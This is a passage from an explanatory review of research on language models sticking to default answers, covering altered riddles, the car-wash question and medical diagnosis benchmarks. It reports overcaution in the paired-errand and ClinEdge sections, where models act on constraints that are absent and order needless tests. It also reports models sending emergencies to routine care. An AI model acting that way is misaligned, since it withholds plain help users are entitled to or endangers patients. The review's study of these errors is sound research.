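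Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, tested more directly whether models fall back on a familiar method. They wrote 158 pairs of short text problems in Chinese, about half of them mathematical. Each pair has an original and an altered version, and the alteration had to change the method of solution, not only the numbers. In one original, two cars start 300 km apart and drive toward each other, and the question is when they will meet. In the altered version, they drive away from each other, so they never meet.

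Across 25 model configurations, accuracy was 52 percentage points lower on the altered problems than on the originals. Reasoning models did better than most others on the originals but not much better on the altered ones. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 86% to 23%, and o1 from 86% to 30%. About a fifth of the altered problems have no solution, and several models were especially bad at recognizing this.

### Riddles without the trick

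Famous riddles make it easier to see where a wrong answer comes from, because their solutions are well known. In one, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The solution is that Friday is his horse's name. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed the riddle so that the cowboy leaves on Monday, which takes no trick to explain. They did the same to 29 other riddles and gave both versions to nine models with their reasoning modes off, and to 100 people. The table shows the results for four of the models and the averages.

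| | Original riddle | Altered riddle |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Average of nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

In 91% of the models' errors on altered riddles, the answer relied on a trick or an unusual reading that the question no longer needed. This pattern is much more specific than a low score in base 9. The models were solving a different problem from the one they were given rather than failing at a difficult one, since the altered riddles require less than the originals.

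To test whether memory was responsible, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The better a model could recite a riddle, the more often it solved the original and the less often it solved the altered version. Each one-standard-deviation increase in the recitation score was associated with 1.43 times the odds of answering the original correctly and 0.76 times the odds of answering the altered version correctly. More exposure to the canonical case seems to have made the atypical one harder. But memorizing a riddle does not always lead to the error. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each recited 43% of the riddles almost perfectly, yet their accuracy on the altered versions differed by more than 50 percentage points.

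The altered riddles have weaknesses as a test. Many still end with "How is this possible?", which suggests there is something to explain, and a few have several reasonable answers, though the researchers accepted alternatives they judged logically valid. But people saw the same wording and gave trick answers to only 12% of the altered riddles, so the wording alone doesn't make the right answer hard to find.

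Reasoning before answering helps, at least with 2025 models. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) collected 25 classic puzzles that leading models solved almost perfectly and wrote 149 variants with different answers. The reasoning model o3 solved 60% of the variants, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58% and Claude Sonnet 4 54%. GPT-4o, which does not reason first, solved 30%. o3 solved 48 variants that GPT-4o did not, while GPT-4o solved only three that o3 did not. The two models also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

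Some of the variants are strange puzzles in their own right, so a low score on them is only partly evidence of an Einstellung effect. In one, a dog crosses a river in heavy rain without wetting its fur. The usual answer to the original riddle is that the river is frozen, but the variant is set on a hot day, and the alternative answer is that the dog is bald.

### Is the model correcting a typing error?

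Someone who types a famous riddle with one word changed may simply have made a mistake. A helpful reader would answer the riddle they meant to ask, and perhaps models do this too. In the toy model, a careful reader who allows for such mistakes can give the same answer as a careless one who underweights evidence. Suppose a detail is never true of patients with the common disease, but one in ten of their records contains it by mistake. The detail is then only ten times as likely to be recorded with the unusual disease as with the common one. With prior odds of 5 to 95, the unusual disease gets a probability of 34%, the same as half weight gave before.

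Models sometimes repair odd words. In one experiment from the *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026), researchers secretly replaced "the" with "doormat" in Qwen2.5-14B's answer to a question about the English alphabet, then let the model continue. It wrote that "doormat" seemed to be a typo and that the user had probably meant the English alphabet. Such repairs would be harder to detect if the model made them without comment.

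Yan and colleagues tested the objection by telling models that the problems were correct and to follow the literal wording. This raised accuracy on the altered problems by about 5 points on average, so by this measure typo correction accounts for roughly a tenth of the 52-point drop. The share was larger for some models, such as o1, whose accuracy rose from 30% to 41%, about a fifth of its drop. The instruction may not have stopped all typo correction, but it clearly affected the models. Some became so literal that they did worse on the original problems, for instance by refusing to say whether a game was fair until someone defined fairness.

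Some alterations look more like slips than others. In a problem about when two cars will meet, a driver going the wrong way could easily be a slip. It is harder to see one in the riddle "Feed me I live, give me water I thrive", where the original ends in "I die", or in a boat that has "more than a single person on board" instead of "not a single person". In base-9 arithmetic, the unusual rule is explicit in the prompt. Models did worse on alterations of riddles they could recite, but this doesn't show whether they were correcting supposed slips, since a model has to know the original to correct a question back to it.

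A cleaner test would use a question that has no famous original. Then there is nothing for the model to correct it to.

### Whether to walk to the car wash

A question like this spread on social media in February 2026. Someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 meters away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommended walking, the default answer for such a short distance, even though the purpose of the trip requires taking the car there. The question is worded normally and contains no errors, so typo correction can't explain the answer.

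Models have the knowledge they need here. *BrainBench* (2026), a collection of similar brainteasers, attributes the errors to a failure to use that knowledge in context. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), an experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.6, gives more direct evidence. With a short prompt that structured its reasoning, the model recommended driving in all 100 trials and mentioned each time that the car had to be at the car wash. With the same instructions inside two longer prompts, it recommended driving in 0 of 20 trials for one and 6 of 20 for the other.

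Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured how distance and purpose compete to influence the answer. They used seven models with published parameters, so they could read the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" directly. They varied the distance from 10 meters to 100 kilometers and calculated the log odds of walking at each point. For comparison, they did the same with a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near.

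None of the seven curves was flat, as a curve would be if the model treated the need for the car as decisive and so preferred driving at every distance. In every model, the curve for the car wash had nearly the same shape as the curve for coffee (correlations of 0.80 to 0.97) and lay lower by a roughly constant amount. The purpose of the trip acted like one more piece of evidence added to the effect of distance, much as in the toy model. Six of the seven models preferred walking at 100 meters and switched to driving only between 200 meters and 3 kilometers.

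The shift ranged from 2.0 to 10.1 in log odds, which means the purpose multiplied the odds of driving by about 7 in one model and by more than 20,000 in another. The model with the largest shift still recommended walking, because its preference for walking short distances was even stronger. "Underweighting" therefore describes only part of the problem, since the detail can have a large effect and still be outweighed by an exaggerated default.

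The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, gave the right answer because it only slightly preferred walking, even to a coffee shop 10 meters away, and a modest shift of 2.5 was enough to tip it toward driving. If the test had included only the car-wash question, the model would have seemed to notice the constraint.

These measurements cover three similar scenarios and score a direct answer, with no reasoning beforehand. The same competition appeared when models wrote out answers to a larger set of everyday questions. When Li and colleagues weakened the misleading cue in 19 scenarios, average accuracy across 14 models rose from 70% to 84%.

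### When models see constraints that are not there

Li and colleagues also built a paired test of 100 scenarios. In each pair, a small edit removes a hidden constraint and reverses the better choice, for example by replacing a couch that someone has to move with a lamp. They ran ten models with their default reasoning settings. A separate group of people chose the action that respects the constraint 96% of the time when it applied and 10% of the time when it didn't. (The researchers kept only scenarios on which these people largely agreed, so the comparison favors people.)

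Most models did well when the constraint applied. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed it, and GPT-5.4 was right 92% of the time. But both models often acted as if the constraint still applied after the edit had removed it. Claude Opus 4.6 did this in 18% of trials and GPT-5.4 in 31%. The rate of this error ranged from 12% to 39% across the ten models, and every model made it more often than it missed a real constraint. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the best balance, slightly better than the people's.

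Underweighting alone can't produce this pattern. More likely, many models have a second default of choosing the cautious or elaborate option when a question looks like a trap. The car-wash question was famous by the time of these tests, and Li and colleagues note that exposure to it may have raised some scores. A model with this default would seem to have learned to notice decisive details unless it was also tested on the other question in the pair.

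The ten models still make the original kind of error in one type of problem, where an object has to be at the destination, as at the car wash. They were right 73% of the time on these problems, compared with at least 92% for every other type of constraint. GPT-5.4 was right 47% of the time. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tires fitted, the models chose driving 46% of the time on average.

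### Looking inside the model

Answers and probabilities show that a default competes with the evidence, but not where in the network this happens. Li and colleagues came a little closer to locating it by hiding parts of the car-wash question. Removing the distance moved every model toward driving, while changing the words about the goal had smaller effects in different directions. The size of the difference depended heavily on what they substituted for the missing words, so they draw no firm conclusion from it.

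They suggest applying a method called patching to paired questions. A researcher runs both versions through a model, copies some of the internal activity from one run into the other and checks whether the answer changes. If copying activity from the couch question into the lamp question makes the model choose as if it had to move a couch, that part of the network represents the constraint. Researchers could then look for the same activity when the model answers wrongly, which could separate two explanations that its answers alone can't distinguish. If the activity is absent, the model never represented the detail, and if it is present, the default overrode the detail at a later stage.

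## How well do models diagnose patients who do not fit the textbook?

A doctor meeting a new patient usually has a few facts and several possible explanations for them. Doctors call the list of explanations the differential diagnosis, and they choose tests to narrow it down. An atypical patient is at particular risk at this stage, because if the right disease is missing from the list, nobody may order the test that would reveal it.

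Few recent studies directly compare how well models diagnose typical and atypical patients. Most test one kind of patient, or vary how much information the model gets about each patient. They show that models make serious errors, but not how many of those errors happen because a patient is atypical.

### A baseline from teaching cases

Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, tested 21 models on 29 teaching cases from a medical reference manual. The newest models included GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The models received each case in steps, from the patient's history and symptoms to the physical examination and laboratory results, and along the way answered questions about which diseases to consider, which tests to order, the final diagnosis and treatment. A model that failed at one step still received the information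 for the next.

All 21 models reached the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time once they had full information, but failed on the initial differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time, according to *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, Mass General Brigham's statement about its own study.

The scoring exaggerates this contrast. Each question had several possible answers, and a response counted as a failure unless it included every right answer and no wrong one. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI chatbots miss initial diagnoses 80% of the time* reports that, by that standard, the failure rate for final diagnoses ranged from 9% for the best models to nearly 40%. The 90% figure therefore apparently comes from a more lenient count. With partial credit, accuracy on the differential was around 75%, according to Peter Attia MD's *clinical performance of ai models*.

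A modest error rate on each option can produce a very high failure rate on the whole list. If a question offers six diseases and a model judges each one correctly 75% of the time, independently of the others, it will get all six right only 18% of the time (0.75<sup>6</sup>) and fail the other 82%. A failure rate above 80% therefore doesn't mean that the right disease was missing from 80% of the lists. The models still did worse on the differential than on the final diagnosis by either measure.

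Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle on a single answer too early, while clinicians keep several possibilities open. The experiment can't support the claim about clinicians, because none took part. The researchers also turned off optional reasoning modes, which might have helped most with differential diagnosis. On the other hand, the cases are public, so some models may have seen them in training. The study does provide a baseline, showing that the models of 2025 could usually diagnose a textbook patient from complete information, even without extended reasoning.

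### Common diseases with unusual symptoms

*Evaluation of ChatGPT-Generated Differential Diagnosis for Common Diseases With Atypical Presentation*, the study most directly relevant to atypical patients, tested GPT-4 in March 2024 on 25 real cases at four levels of atypicality. GPT-4 read the records in Japanese and listed possible diagnoses in order of likelihood. All the patients had diseases the researchers considered common, such as asthma, shingles and appendicitis.

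| Level | Patients | Right diagnosis ranked first | Right diagnosis in the first five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (closest to typical) | 6 | 1 | 4 or 5 |
| 2 | 9 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 (most atypical) | 6 | 0 | 1 |

The published top-five accuracy falls from 67% at the first level to 17% at the last, but each of those levels has only six patients, so the drop is from four correct diagnoses to one. The count of four is also doubtful, because the case-by-case results show that GPT-4 ranked the right diagnosis fifth for a man with acute HIV infection, while the summary by level counts him as a miss. If the case-by-case results are right, accuracy at the first level was 83%.

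Shikino and colleagues combined the levels of atypicality into two groups and reported that GPT-4 did significantly better on the less atypical patients (*p* = .048). A *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real effect, and researchers conventionally call a result significant when *p* is below .05. The reported value fits the case-by-case results, in which GPT-4 succeeded with 9 of the 15 less atypical patients and 2 of the 10 more atypical ones. If the HIV patient counts as a miss, the first figure drops to 8 of 15 and the same test gives a *p*-value of about .10, which is not significant. Fisher's exact test, which statisticians often prefer for groups this small, gives about .10 even with 9 of 15.

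The levels also contain different diseases. GPT-4 ranked asthma first for a patient at level 1 and missed a tear in the wall of the aorta in a patient at level 4. An aortic tear might be harder to diagnose than asthma even in a typical patient. GPT-4's first guess was right for only one of the six patients at level 1, so even the most typical cases in this set were far from canonical.

Shikino and colleagues also cite an earlier study of complex cases from a Japanese hospital, in which GPT-4's first five diagnoses included the right one for 81% of patients. In their own study of atypical cases, the figure was 44%. The gap fits the idea that atypical presentation adds a difficulty beyond complexity, but the two sets of cases came from different places and were selected differently. These results are also dated, since GPT-4 is several generations behind current models.

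### A thousand simulated headaches

With simulated patients, researchers can run far more cases and know exactly which facts the model has. *Medical errors in large language models revealed using 1,000 synthetic clinical transcripts* (Auger and Scott, 2026) used a program to generate 1,000 consultations about headache and facial pain. For each patient, the program picked one of 33 diagnoses, each about equally often, then assigned symptoms that met the official criteria for that diagnosis. For example, the criteria for hypnic headache, which wakes people at night, require attacks lasting 15 minutes to 4 hours, so the program picked a duration in that range. It filled in the remaining details at random, within plausible limits.

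A language model then turned these facts into a patient's replies to a doctor's scripted questions. The patients ranged from terse to rambling and varied in how anxious they were and how well they spoke English. GPT-5.2 and the smaller GPT-5-mini read the transcripts and gave a differential diagnosis. They also answered separate questions about scans, drugs and how urgently the patient needed care.

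With a complete history, GPT-5.2 included the right diagnosis in its list for 97.5% of patients and GPT-5-mini for 84.9%. Many of these patients had odd combinations of incidental details and described them in odd ways, which a strong model can evidently handle. But every complete history also contained the features that the official criteria require. These headache patients therefore differ from the woman whose heart attack causes only nausea and fatigue, because she lacks the main symptom of her disease.

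The program also produced incomplete histories, in which the doctor had asked only 80, 60, 40 or 20% of the questions. At 20%, the transcript covered about 8 of 40 clinical features. Both models still listed migraine, tension headache and trigeminal neuralgia (a nerve pain in the face) for every patient who had them, but accuracy on less common diagnoses fell steeply. At 20%, the right answer appeared in half of the lists or fewer for each of subarachnoid hemorrhage (bleeding around the brain), meningitis, acute angle-closure glaucoma (which can blind a patient quickly) and a sudden narrowing of the brain's arteries.

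These figures by diagnosis are rough because each diagnosis had only about six patients at each level. The perfect scores on common headaches are also less impressive than they look, because a model that puts migraine on every list will never miss a migraine, even if it makes no use of the transcript.

Some of the decline would affect a perfect reasoner too. If the doctor never asked how suddenly the pain began, a hemorrhage can look much like an ordinary headache, and the prior odds favor the ordinary headache. (In the simulation, a hemorrhage was as likely as a migraine, but a model with ordinary medical knowledge would not expect that.)

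However, a good reasoner would recognize how little it knew. The table compares how the two models behave with complete histories and with one-fifth of the information.

| | GPT-5.2, complete | GPT-5.2, one-fifth | GPT-5-mini, complete | GPT-5-mini, one-fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of diagnoses listed | 5.28 | 5.27 | 5.42 | 5.26 |
| Declined to decide about a scan or spinal tap | 5.2% | 13.8% | 3.5% | 7.2% |
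| Emergencies sent to routine care or self-care | 7.0% | 42.9% | 9.3% | 54.8% |

GPT-5.2's lists of possible diagnoses stayed the same length when the history was sparse, and GPT-5-mini's got slightly shorter. The prompt asked for a comprehensive differential, so a sparse history should naturally have led to longer lists. For scans and spinal taps, the models could answer that it was inappropriate to decide from the current information, but they seldom did, even with four-fifths of the history missing.

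The last row is the most worrying, because the best care doesn't always follow from the most likely diagnosis. Suppose a missed emergency does 500 times as much harm as an unnecessary urgent appointment. Urgent care is the better choice whenever the probability of an emergency is above about 1 in 500, even if an ordinary headache is by far the most likely diagnosis. Auger and Scott found models advising against a spinal tap even when they had listed subarachnoid hemorrhage as a possibility.

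Auger and Scott say that clinicians, unlike the models, become more cautious when they have less information. That is plausible, but they tested no clinicians on these transcripts. The setup also made mistakes more likely. The models could not ask the patient questions, every transcript ended with a normal neurological examination, and the question about urgency did not offer "insufficient information" as an answer. The measure of unsafe advice includes only real emergencies, so a model that sent every headache patient to the emergency department would get a perfect score.

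One of the most striking figures rests on very few patients. Auger and Scott report that when at least 60% of the history was missing, both models rejected spinal taps in 100% of the hemorrhage cases that needed one. Across all levels of information, GPT-5.2 rejected the procedure in 12.5% of such cases, and the published percentages fit a total of 16 patients. If there were 16, GPT-5.2 rejected the procedure for only two of them, so its 100% covers at most two patients. The table's figures on emergencies are more reliable, since they seem to come from more than 40 patients at each level.

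GPT-5.2 also gave unsafe advice on urgency to 23.5% of the women with emergencies and 7.3% of the men. The symptoms came from the same diagnostic criteria for both sexes, so less typical symptoms in the women probably do not explain the difference. It could still reflect chance differences between the two groups in diagnosis or in how much of the history was missing.

### Models that have to request the evidence

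The models in the headache study had to work with the answers to whatever the scripted doctor had asked. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models that had to request the information themselves. The 20 cases were complex blood cancers, each with three rounds covering the patient's first visit, the first week in hospital and the planning of long-term treatment. In each round, a model read a short scenario, requested findings one at a time, and then gave a diagnosis, a differential and a treatment plan.

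Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest overall, at 68%, and the average was 56%. Every model did worst on the differential, as in Rao and colleagues' study. In the first two rounds, the models obtained about 57% of the available findings. In the last round they obtained only 26%, and several requested one or two items before answering. They often did not request the genetic tests that determine the exact type of cancer and its treatment.

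Models that requested a larger share of the findings scored higher (correlation 0.69). This doesn't show that requesting more would have raised a given model's score, because a better model may be better at both choosing tests and interpreting the results. An experiment could separate these two skills by giving the same model all the findings at once.

The researchers also found that when a model's first diagnosis was wrong or only partly right, its last was still not fully right 66% of the time. This resembles the Einstellung effect, but it may also have happened because the last round required a much more specific answer. About half of the diagnoses that were right in the first round also lost full credit by the end. In one case, models recognized that a bone marrow disorder had turned into acute leukemia but got only partial credit because they did not give the leukemia's complete classification.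 Completely wrong diagnoses fell from 17% in the first round to 12% in the last. The best models were also much less likely to stay with a flawed diagnosis. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six of its initial errors, and Claude Opus 4.6 corrected seven of eight.

The models' written reasoning usually looked sound. Braitsch and colleagues rated it for 17 models on a ten-point scale designed for doctors' notes, and 91% of the ratings were at or above the threshold for high quality. A model can reason sensibly from the results it has and still get the diagnosis wrong because it never requested the result that would have changed its conclusion. Noticing a decisive detail in the record may therefore not be enough for atypical patients, because a complete written case already includes that detail, while in a clinic someone has to think of looking for it. All 20 cases were difficult, however, so the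 study doesn't show whether models search less thoroughly when a patient seems typical.

### Thirty-two cases chosen to defeat pattern matching

The lowest scores come from cases that doctors picked because they expected models to fail. *ClinEdge* (Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan, 2026) uses 32 real cases collected by an orthopedic surgeon. Each has at least one feature that clinical experts thought would defeat pattern matching, such as a second fracture that is easy to overlook, a history that conflicts with the X-ray, or a reason the usual operation would be wrong for that patient. The surgeon graded every response against what had actually happened to the patient, and a panel of 19 other physicians checked the grades.

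Seven systems, including ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, took the test through their public interfaces at the highest reasoning setting available. They passed 47 of 224 attempts, or 21%. The best two systems passed eight cases each and the worst two passed five each, a difference that chance could easily explain. All seven failed one of the published cases, in which a 73-year-old woman has a painful, swollen knee after a fall, three years after a knee replacement. Given the same X-ray, most diagnosed a fracture near the artificial joint, but some placed it in the thighbone and others in the shinbone. Two recommended replacing the joint again, which the graders considered unnecessary.

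All seven systems failed on 11 of the 32 cases, and on one hip X-ray they all overlooked the same second fracture. Sharma and colleagues argue that the cause is probably training data that the systems share, and that asking a second system therefore offers little protection against error. Any two systems agreed on pass or fail 74% of the time, compared with the 67% expected if their failures were independent. This gap is weaker evidence for shared training data than it seems, because the 67% figure assumes that all the cases are equally hard. If some X-rays are harder to read, systems with nothing in common will also tend to fail on the same ones.

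Identical wrong answers would be better evidence. On 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases, most of the systems chose the same wrong option. This agreement is less surprising because the researchers took several of the wrong options from answers that systems had already given when they had no options to choose from.

Some results also changed with the question format. Seven systems answered six cases as both multiple-choice and open questions, with the same patient and images. In 16 of the 42 comparisons, a system passed one version and failed the other. For a patient with a worn cervical spine, all seven passed the open question, but only one passed the multiple-choice version. The other six chose the same unnecessary operation. According to the graders, a system could pass an open question by describing every reasonable option, then choose badly when it had to pick one.

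Only one case contained no image. It described symptoms that sound alarming but have a harmless explanation, which the text provides. Six of the seven systems recommended the same tests for a serious disease. They were too cautious here, whereas GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini were not cautious enough about sparse headache histories. Both results would make sense if models respond mainly to how alarming a description sounds. The headache transcripts often lacked the alarming facts, and in this case the facts that made the symptoms harmless had too little influence. A single case can't establish this, but it resembles the errands in the previous section, where models acted on a constraint that an edit had removed.

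ClinEdge has no matched typical cases, such as a plain fracture of the same hip, so it can't show how much of the failure comes from the cases being atypical. The other 31 cases all involve images, nearly always X-rays, and Sharma and colleagues cite studies in which similar systems were far worse than clinicians at finding ordinary fractures. A system that reads X-rays badly could fail most of these cases even if it had no tendency to fall back on a default answer. M-ARC and MedEinst, two medical tests built around a decisive detail, are better suited to isolating that tendency.

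The test also has no results from physicians, who miss diagnoses in hard cases too. Each system answered each case only once, although the researchers noticed that some answers changed when they asked again on another date. They also say they may sell evaluations on the 28 unpublished cases, which gives them an interest in the test being hard. ClinEdge is good evidence that the systems of late 2026 can still fail badly on real patients, and no system expressed uncertainty or asked for better images on any case it failed. But 21% is not an estimate of how often the systems are right about atypical patients in general.

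### Rare diseases

Low accuracy on rare diseases is different from low accuracy on atypical presentations. *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models* (Wang, Yang and Guo, 2026) compared how four Chinese models, including DeepSeek-V3, diagnosed 28 cases of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a common lung disease, and 28 cases of relapsing polychondritis, a rare autoimmune disease that inflames cartilage. The models first used the medical history to rank three possible diagnoses, then gave a final diagnosis after seeing the examination and test results.

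Averaged over the four models, the first guess was right for 88% of the patients with the common disease and 21% of those with the rare one. After the tests, accuracy was 89% and 51%, so the gap narrowed from 66 percentage points to 38. Bayes' rule predicts part of this pattern, since a rare disease should seldom be the first guess from a history alone, but accuracy on it should approach accuracy on the common disease once the evidence is good. The gap narrowed much more for some models than for others. Doubao 1.5 and Kimi K1.5 both had a final accuracy close to 90% on the common disease, but on the rare one Doubao 1.5 reached 79% and Kimi K1.5 only 25%.

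Wang and colleagues also sorted the 61 errors on the rare disease by type. In only 9 of them, a model identified clues to a rare disease but still favored a common one. In 21, it missed a negative finding, such as a test result that should have ruled a disease out. The models therefore failed to use decisive details, as well as favoring common diseases. Rarity is also not the only difference between the two diseases compared. Polychondritis affects several organs at once, while the lung disease mostly affects one, so polychondritis would probably be harder to diagnose even if it were common.

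Accuracy was even lower across a much wider range of rare diseases, at least for older models. In *Consistent performance of large language models in rare disease diagnosis*, Chimirri, Caufield and colleagues (2025) converted 4,917 published cases of 360 genetic diseases into short descriptions in ten languages. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o ranked the right disease first for 19.9% of the English descriptions and in its top ten for 31.2%.

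First-guess accuracy in the other nine languages was nearly the same, between 16.9% and 20.6%. English accounts for about 43% of web pages and Czech for about 1%, yet accuracy in Czech was 18%. If having few documents in a language limited a model's medical knowledge, Czech should have scored much lower. GPT-4o apparently used what it had learned in English to interpret findings in Czech. It had to answer in English, so it didn't need the Czech names of the diseases. How often training text describes a disease may still matter a great deal, but Chimirri and colleagues did not compare accuracy with the number of documents about each disease.

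Published case reports tend to be tidier than hospital records. In *MIMIC-RD*, Eiz AlDin, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 1,000 hospital patients and found 145 with a confirmed rare disease. They gave five open models a list of each patient's symptoms and other findings, about 128 on average, and asked for the ten most likely rare diseases. Llama 3.3 70B did best and named 40% of the diseases. They tested no leading commercial models, so the results are weak evidence of what the best systems can do.

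Eiz AlDin and colleagues compared each patient's findings with the profile of the disease in Orphanet, a database of rare diseases, which gives a rough measure of how typical the patient was. Patients whose disease a model named shared more findings with the profile than patients whose disease it missed. So even among people with rare diseases, the models did better with those who fit the standard description. But a patient who shares few findings with the profile also gives the model less evidence, and many of the 128 findings may have come from unrelated illnesses.

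## What happens when one decisive detail of a textbook case changes?

In one multiple-choice question, a drowsy patient takes warfarin and aspirin, which both make bleeding more likely. The default answer is to suspect bleeding in the brain, but this patient has "Nobrain syndrome", an invented condition in which the entire brain is missing, so bleeding there is impossible. The correct answer is to obtain more of the patient's history. The other options are two kinds of brain scan, another recording of brain waves, and treatment to restore clotting. GPT-4o chose to restore clotting, and wrote that the drowsiness and an abnormal brain-wave recording suggested a possible hemorrhage.

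This is one of 100 multiple-choice questions in M-ARC (the medical abstraction and reasoning corpus), which Kim and colleagues wrote to provoke the Einstellung effect. The questions require little medical knowledge, and the researchers kept only those that at least two of three physicians considered reasonable for a new medical graduate. A wrong answer is therefore more likely to come from misusing a fact than from not knowing it.

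In some questions, a familiar threshold doesn't apply. In one, a man who has always lived on a space station normally has a blood pressure of about 90/60. He now appears to be asleep, with a pressure of 75/59 and a slow pulse. The right answer is to try to wake him, but GPT-4o chose norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure. Other questions leave out something a doctor would need to know before acting. "Seek more information" is an answer option in 53 of the 100 questions.

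A third example shows how hard such questions are to write. A four-year-old boy was born without a left arm and lost his right arm below the elbow a month ago. He now has broken legs after a car accident, and a nurse measures a very low blood pressure of 55/30 on his right arm. The reasoning model o1 chose to measure it again on his forehead, citing specialized cuffs that don't exist. The official answer is to start fluids at a maintenance rate, because Kim and colleagues consider a reading from an amputated arm untrustworthy. But a blood pressure cuff goes around the upper arm, which the boy still has. If the reading is correct, he may be in shock and need fluids much faster. Fluids are still the best of the five options, though not quite for the reason given.

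### From 50% to 75% in a year

In February 2025, Kim and colleagues published results for models available by the end of 2024. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 50% and o1 scored 48%, while five physicians averaged 66%. A revised version in November 2025 added DeepSeek-R1 (52%) and DeepSeek-V3 (50%). The physicians scored significantly higher than all four models.

Reasoning before answering made little difference in this round. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on the same base as DeepSeek-V3, scored only 2 points higher than V3, and o1 scored slightly lower than Gemini 1.5 Pro, which does not reason first.

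In January 2026, several of the same researchers tested newer models at their highest reasoning settings. In *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving*, Shidara, Prem and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.1 did best, averaging 75%. The scores of Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 Fast did not differ significantly from the physicians' average. Models that do not reason before answering still did poorly.

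"Not significantly different" is a weak result with only five physicians. The 95% confidence interval for their average is 55% to 75%, so the comparison could easily miss a real difference of several points in either direction. The published interval for Claude Opus 4.1 is narrower, at 74% to 76%, but it seems to reflect only variation across repeated runs on the same questions. Treating the 100 questions as a sample of all the questions one could write in this style widens the interval to about 67% to 84%. The improvement since the first round is too large for either problem to put it in doubt.

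Most models score well below this level. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) ran 61 models, many of them small, on a large collection of medical tests. The models averaged 37% on M-ARC, compared with 78% on MedQA, a standard set of medical exam questions.

The M-ARC researchers also measured the models' confidence by asking each question 15 times, changing the patient's age by a few days each time, and checking how often the answers agreed. A model that gave the same answer in 12 of 15 runs counted as 80% confident in it. They then calculated the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). A wrong answer given in all 15 runs scores 1, the worst possible, while one given in only 8 runs scores about 0.28.

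By this measure, the 2024 models were overconfident, especially the smaller ones. The newer reasoning models were generally better calibrated, so disagreement between runs was a useful warning that an answer might be wrong, although they still made some confident errors.

### The questions most physicians missed

Shidara and colleagues looked separately at the 20 questions that at least three of the five physicians got wrong. Claude Opus 4.1 was consistently right (correct in at least 11 of 15 runs) on 55% of these and consistently wrong on 25%. The five best models were consistently right on 55 to 70%. The researchers suggest that these models may be less susceptible than people to the Einstellung effect.

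However, the physicians' errors look much like chance. Suppose that all 100 questions were equally hard and that each physician had a 66% chance of answering each one correctly. Chance alone would then produce about 22 questions that at least three of the five physicians missed, and the physicians' accuracy on those questions would be about 35%. The actual figures were 20 questions and 36%. The 20 questions therefore may not be especially misleading to people, and another five physicians might have missed a different 20. The comparison also unfairly favored the models, because the researchers chose these questions because physicians had answered them incorrectly.

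Kim and colleagues had used the same 20 questions to look for flaws in the test. DeepSeek-R1 was consistently right on nine and consistently wrong on eight. They argue that ambiguous questions would have produced mixed answers. That is a reasonable argument against ambiguity, but a mistake in the answer key would also make a good model look consistently wrong. They inspected the eight questions that both DeepSeek-R1 and most physicians missed, and found no systematic flaw.

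### Does a bizarre question give the trap away?

Kim and colleagues agree that M-ARC's questions, which include one about a patient without a brain, are unlikely to come up in practice. They say that they wanted to expose failures rather than predict performance in a clinic. This defends the first round, in which the models failed, better than it defends the second, because a model that has learned to treat strange questions as likely tricks could do well on M-ARC and still overlook an inconspicuous detail in an ordinary record.

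M-ARC also has no ordinary versions of its questions, so we can't tell from it whether the models that declined to scan the patient without a brain would scan a drowsy patient who has one. They could plausibly decline that scan too, because models in the paired errands described earlier often acted on a constraint that an edit had removed.

The "seek more information" option could help a model that simply prefers cautious answers. But *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty* (2026) is some evidence against a general preference of that kind. In that experiment, researchers removed the right answer from medical exam questions and added the option "I abstain". Leading models rarely chose it, even when the researchers hid the question itself. (Asking for more history may still come more naturally to a model than refusing to answer.)

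Finally, the questions and answers have been public since February 2025, and the four models that matched the physicians all came out later. Some may have trained on the questions, and Shidara and colleagues do not report checking for this. A model that had memorized the whole test would score well above 75%, but partial exposure could explain some of the improvement.

### Swapping one fact in an ordinary case

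*MedEinst*, a paired test with ordinary-looking patients, avoids several of these problems. Chen, Zhu and colleagues built 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases. They released the test in January 2026 and published it that July at ACL, a major conference on language technology.

In one pair of cases, a 22-year-old smoker has sudden, knife-like chest pain, trouble breathing, a fast pulse, low oxygen and a family history of pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. The two versions differ only in his own medical history. In the control version, he has had a pneumothorax before, and the right diagnosis is another pneumothorax. In the trap version, he has instead had a deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that usually forms in the leg, and the right diagnosis is a pulmonary embolism, a clot that has traveled to the lungs. A model that Chen and colleagues tested diagnosed a pneumothorax both times.

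They produced the pairs in four steps:

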